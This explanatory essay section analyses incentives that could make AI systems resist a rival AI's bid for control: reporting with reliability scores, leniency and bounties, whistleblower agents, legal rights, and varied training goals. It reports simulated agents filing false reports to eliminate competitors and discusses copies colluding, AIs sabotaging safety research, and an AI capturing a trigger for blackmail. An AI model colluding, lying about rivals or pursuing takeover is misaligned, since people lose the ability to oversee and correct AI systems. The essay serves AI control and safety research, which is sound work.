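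A kernel shows which system acted but not that system's goals. A developer could register a thousand copies of one model separately, and if they all aimed for the same state of the world, they might gain more from a successful bid for control than from any reward for exposing it. In that case, copies would report outsiders but not each other. Developers could test for this by staging the same offence by a copy and by an unrelated system, then comparing how often other copies reported each.

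*Friendlier AI through politics* raises another objection, though to an earlier version of Brin's idea. It argues that AI systems that compete politely and never use force on one another are already friendly, so Brin assumes the hard part is already solved. This is only partly fair, because a selfish system might keep the rules to avoid losing its trading partners. But that threat works only if rivals stop trading with a defector before it is close to victory.

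### When agents lie about their competitors

If a report can remove an AI system from a market, its competitors have a reason to report it falsely. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) examined this problem in three simulated environments, each with 15 rounds. In an advertising market, agents wrote social media posts about products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites. In a chatbot market, pairs of agents answered the same request and five simulated users chose between the answers. In a fishery, agents shared a lake that started with 3,000 fish, and overfishing could ruin the fishery for everyone. The rules came from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

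Any agent could report another for breaking the rules. At first, a single report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

Ye and Steinhardt made half of the agents bad. In some runs, they fine-tuned a model on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to the three environments. In others, they told the agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or direct orders to misuse the reports.

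In the advertising and chatbot markets, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained the bad agents to file false reports, but some of them, and none of the good agents, wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor.

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offender. An advertiser, by contrast, gains from the removal of any competitor, whether or not it broke a rule.

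A bid for control resembles the fishery more than the advertising market because it threatens every rival at once, which suggests that selfish rivals would have reason to name the right culprit. But each agent in the fishery could see exactly how much the others had caught, whereas a defector would hide its preparations. The result also didn't hold for agents instructed to win at all costs, which filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

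Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make reporting harder to abuse. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. This did better than the original rule in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and equally well in the other. But a liar could try again in the next round. Another method removed any agent whose report failed the check, which deterred liars but also punished honest mistakes.

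The remaining methods gave each agent a reliability score. In the basic version,

score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and *f* is the number that the checker has rejected. A new agent starts at two thirds. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused agent, and the checker examines the case only when that total reaches two thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger a check on its own, but a known liar can't.

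An agent can get around this by mixing true and false reports. If half of its reports are false, its score never falls below one half, so two such agents can still have anyone investigated. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each false report cost more than the one before:

score = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)).

If *k* is 3, an agent with five confirmed and five rejected reports scores 0.13, compared with 0.54 under the basic formula.

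Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each method removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents, on a scale where 1 equals chance. The escalating version never scored below 1.77 and came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing agents whose reports failed the check scored 6.83 against chatbots directly told to abuse the reports, but only 0.72 against fine-tuned ones. The escalating version is therefore safer for a designer who doesn't know what kind of liar to expect.

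The scoring is less reliable against an agent that behaves honestly for a long time before defecting. An agent with 100 confirmed reports and one rejected report still scores 0.96, so a system could build trust for years and then use it for one important lie, though the lie would also have to fool the checker. Honest agents can also lose influence. With *k* at 3, a new agent that makes one mistaken report falls to 0.33 and needs another agent's support to trigger its next check. This could delay a crucial warning if there are only four rivals, though it matters little among 64 agents.

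If a reporting system of this kind were failing, it would remove honest systems about as often as rule-breakers. A platform could check for this by having a stronger model re-examine a sample of cases. Ye and Steinhardt checked their own measure of rule-breaking in a similar way, and the two judges agreed on 81 to 89 percent of agents. Even accurate reports only provide warning. The simulations removed offenders automatically, but rivals would have to overpower a real defector.

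### Making conspirators betray each other

Reports can also break up a bargain between a defector and its partners. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews how governments fight cartels and adapts their methods to AI agents. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel, and the European Commission fined other members €2.93 billion.

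In the joint bid described earlier, with the two smallest systems standing aside, the jackal could expect 24 points from joining the wolf, up from the 20 it already had. A reward of more than 4 points would therefore make informing on the wolf the better choice, even if the jackal trusted the wolf completely. The authorities could take this reward from the wolf's 30 points. One informer might be enough, since Drexler's conditions suggest that a secret plan can fail if a single participant refuses.

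An AI conspirator might still fear retaliation if it informed on the others. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed for pricing algorithms, which guarantees the income of the first seller to leave a cartel but pays only if the others punish it by cutting their prices. In theory, the guarantee breaks up the cartel without anyone having to pay. A government could similarly promise to replace any computing power that an informer lost to retaliation. But both this promise and immunity from punishment are worthless if the conspiracy succeeds, so neither would do much to tempt a conspirator that was almost certain of winning.

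Bounties also reward systems that never joined the conspiracy. Idowu and colleagues also suggest dedicated whistleblower agents. Some would watch messages and shared memory without competing themselves, and would earn rewards only for detecting secret cooperation. Others would disturb a market to see whether suspicious coordination survived. Because reporting would be their whole job, these agents would have little reason to leave it to others. They might still stay silent if they came from the defector's model family and shared its goal, so developers would need to test them with staged conspiracies.

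AI systems could exploit rewards for reporting conspiracies by taking turns to collude and report. The reward therefore has to be large enough to break up a real conspiracy but too small to make staging one profitable. If it were too large, the same few systems would keep exposing one another in minor plots.

A developer could also escape a ban by changing 1 percent of a model's parameters and releasing the result under a new name. Comparing the two models' wrong answers might reveal that one was derived from the other. Systems that cooperate without any explicit plan are harder to deal with, because they may have no agreement to disclose.

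Most of the direct evidence for these tools comes from research on price-fixing. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated collusion between pricing algorithms. Nobody has an equally simple way to tell whether an AI system is preparing to seize control.

An AI system that informs on another also needs somewhere to report. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of official channels, from a company's compliance office to an independent auditor and then a regulator. In an emergency, an AI system could skip the compliance office. Investigators would check each report, and a pseudonym would protect the system that made it.

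Slavkovik and colleagues designed these channels for a system to report the company that made it. They call reports about other agents "perhaps the most difficult case to argue", because it is unclear how much one agent learns about another. The option to skip the compliance office could be essential for rivals, since copies of the defector might be working there. Developers could test the channels by planting evidence of a plot and timing how long a person took to respond. Speed also matters when warning other AI systems, because in Vaid's experiments honest warnings worked much better before a cheat had gained acceptance.

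### Giving AI systems something to lose

Legal rights could give an AI system a lasting stake in the existing order, whereas rewards and immunity apply only to a single act. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a misaligned system has almost nothing to lose under present law. Its owner will want to retrain it or shut it down, because a system that shares more of the owner's goals is more valuable. Threatening further punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

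Salib and Goldstein model relations between people and an AI system as a prisoner's dilemma. If they leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would do better at peace than if both attacked.

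In their view, simply giving AI systems a right not to be shut down would not reliably solve the problem. The right would disadvantage people, so AI systems would expect people to withdraw it eventually. A contract not to attack would not help either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Courts can enforce ordinary trades, however. An AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. To rely on such a deal, it would need the right to make contracts, own what it earned and sue anyone who harmed it. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 points from a successful attack.

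This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but for an impatient enough system no number is enough. If a system values each trade 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 points, so it would still prefer a successful attack. Legal rights would therefore do little to restrain a very impatient system that could seize control.

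Even patient parties should attack if they expect the other side to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to be a threat. People could exploit such systems, so giving up that advantage to trade with them would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

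The five-system example shows how large a stake might have to be. Suppose the defector manages 30 points for its owner but gets nothing for its own goals. In the original version, a bid for control against four united rivals is worth 27 points to it, so it attacks. To deter it, people would have to let it own at least 27 of the 30 points. About 14 would be enough if chances of winning are proportional to the square of power, and about 8 if chances are proportional to power but the defector values resources by their square root.

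Owning property would do less to make rivals resist. Suppose the system with 20 percent of the power owned 5 of the points it managed. By joining the other three resisters, it would cut the defector's chance of winning by 7.5 percentage points, which would save it only 0.375 points on average. It would want the bid to fail but would risk very little to help stop it. Legal rights to property would therefore need to be combined with rewards for resisting.

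Rights would also let AI systems become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system could spend its earnings on improving itself or buying weapons until it no longer needed people. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to disclose information to regulators. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system gain power, even if the violation harmed nobody. They would also deny AI systems a right to reproduce, because copies could quickly outnumber people and coordinate with one another.

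Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights would at worst delay a conflict, because in their model a moderately powerful system without rights is practically certain to attack. But a delayed conflict could be more destructive. It is also doubtful that a system would attack if it already gets some of what it wants, or dislikes what seizing control would require. Such a system might have stayed peaceful without rights, and the wealth it gained through them could make it powerful enough for an attempt to be worthwhile. Regulators could watch for this by tracking how much property and computing power each model family controls.

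Developers could offer AI systems some of these benefits before the law changes. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money for misaligned systems that helped people, for instance by revealing their own misalignment or by no longer sabotaging safety research. The foundation would keep most of the money until people had better tools to check whether a system had kept its side of the deal. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* roughly estimates that a company that promised 10 percent of its equity for such payments might reduce the risk of AI takeover by about 1 percent of its present level, or 0.1 percentage points.

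Salib and Goldstein also suggest directly increasing the damage that conflict would do. In an emergency, people could trigger a mechanism that crippled the production of advanced AI chips, which would probably hurt AI systems much more than people. If the fight in the original five-system example destroyed 25 percent of the prize instead of 10, the bid would not be worth making even if the rival with 20 percent stood aside. But a false alarm would do the same damage without any benefit, and an AI system that captured the trigger could use it for blackmail.

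### Training different goals on purpose

None of these incentives would reliably turn AI systems against each other if they want the same outcome. A misaligned system too weak to take over could behave well while secretly helping a stronger successor that shared its goal. An unsigned and undated note, *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, proposes to prevent this by giving successive generations of AI systems different initial goals.

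Between generations, developers would change features such as the model's architecture, its random starting values or the order of its training data. They would still try to give every generation good goals by the end of training. If they failed, the variation might leave a misaligned system and its successor with different goals, so the system would have less reason to help the successor. Redwood Research also suggests changing the training data itself for this purpose.

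The note expresses the system's choice as an inequality. Let *c* be the value of the reward that people offer for cooperation and *t* the value to the system of a takeover by later AI. Let *w* be the probability that people stay in control even if the system betrays them, and *d* the amount by which its betrayal raises the probability of a takeover. The system cooperates with people if

*cw* > (*t* − *c*)*d*.

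Suppose *c* is 0.1, *w* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1. If the successor shares the system's goal completely, *t* is 1. The left side is then 0.05 and the right side is 0.09, so the system betrays people. If different training reduces *t* to 0.2, the right side falls to 0.01 and the system cooperates.

It isn't clear that developers can vary goals this way. The note concedes that a system's task might determine its goal, so that every personal assistant ended up wanting to help its user, whatever its architecture. Some indirect evidence suggests that diversity helps. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which a variety of algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. But agents can fail to coordinate for reasons other than having different goals.

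Giving systems different goals also makes it more likely that at least one has a bad goal. Suppose any training method has a 10 percent chance of producing systems that would try to seize control. If five systems share one method, there is a 10 percent chance that all five would try and a 90 percent chance that none would. If each is trained with an independent method, the chance that all five would try falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one would rises to 41 percent.

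Whether deliberate diversity reduces the overall risk depends on how well the other systems resist. Suppose a takeover is certain if two or more systems are bad. Five independent methods are then safer than one only if the four good systems stop a lone bad one more than 94 percent of the time. If a takeover is certain only with three or more bad systems, the good ones have to stop one or two bad systems more than 77 percent of the time. Diversity is therefore a good idea only if resistance is already fairly reliable. Otherwise, developers would do better to focus on one method they understand well. Varying the goals of successive generations carries a similar risk, because a developer might replace a system that turned out well with one that did not.

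If the variation failed, an older system might overlook faults in its successor that it would report in an unrelated model. Developers could test for this by planting the same faults in the successor and an unrelated model, then comparing what the older system reports. Reporting fewer faults in the successor would be a warning sign, but a lack of difference would prove little, because a system carefully hiding its scheming would report the faults in both models.

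The table shows which condition each measure would strengthen, the evidence for it and its main weakness.

| Measure | Condition it strengthens | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identities and rewards for informing | Willingness to pay the cost of resisting | Brin's comparison with human institutions | Copies with a shared goal protect each other |
| Reliability scores for reports | Enough warning | Simulations by Ye and Steinhardt | A trusted system tells one decisive lie |
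| Leniency and bounties | No better bargain with the defector | Human cartels and simulated pricing | Systems stage conspiracies to collect rewards |
| Dedicated whistleblower agents | Enough warning and less free-riding | A proposal by Idowu and colleagues | The agents share the defector's goal |
| Official reporting channels | Enough warning | A proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues | Nobody acts on the report in time |
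| Rights to contract, own property and sue | A stake worth defending | Salib and Goldstein's model and studies of human trade | AI systems grow rich enough to do without people |
| A way to cripple chip production | Deterrence when some rivals stand aside | A suggestion by Salib and Goldstein | A false alarm or a captured trigger |
| Different goals for successive generations | Distinct goals | Indirect evidence from collusion experiments | More chances of producing a bad goal |
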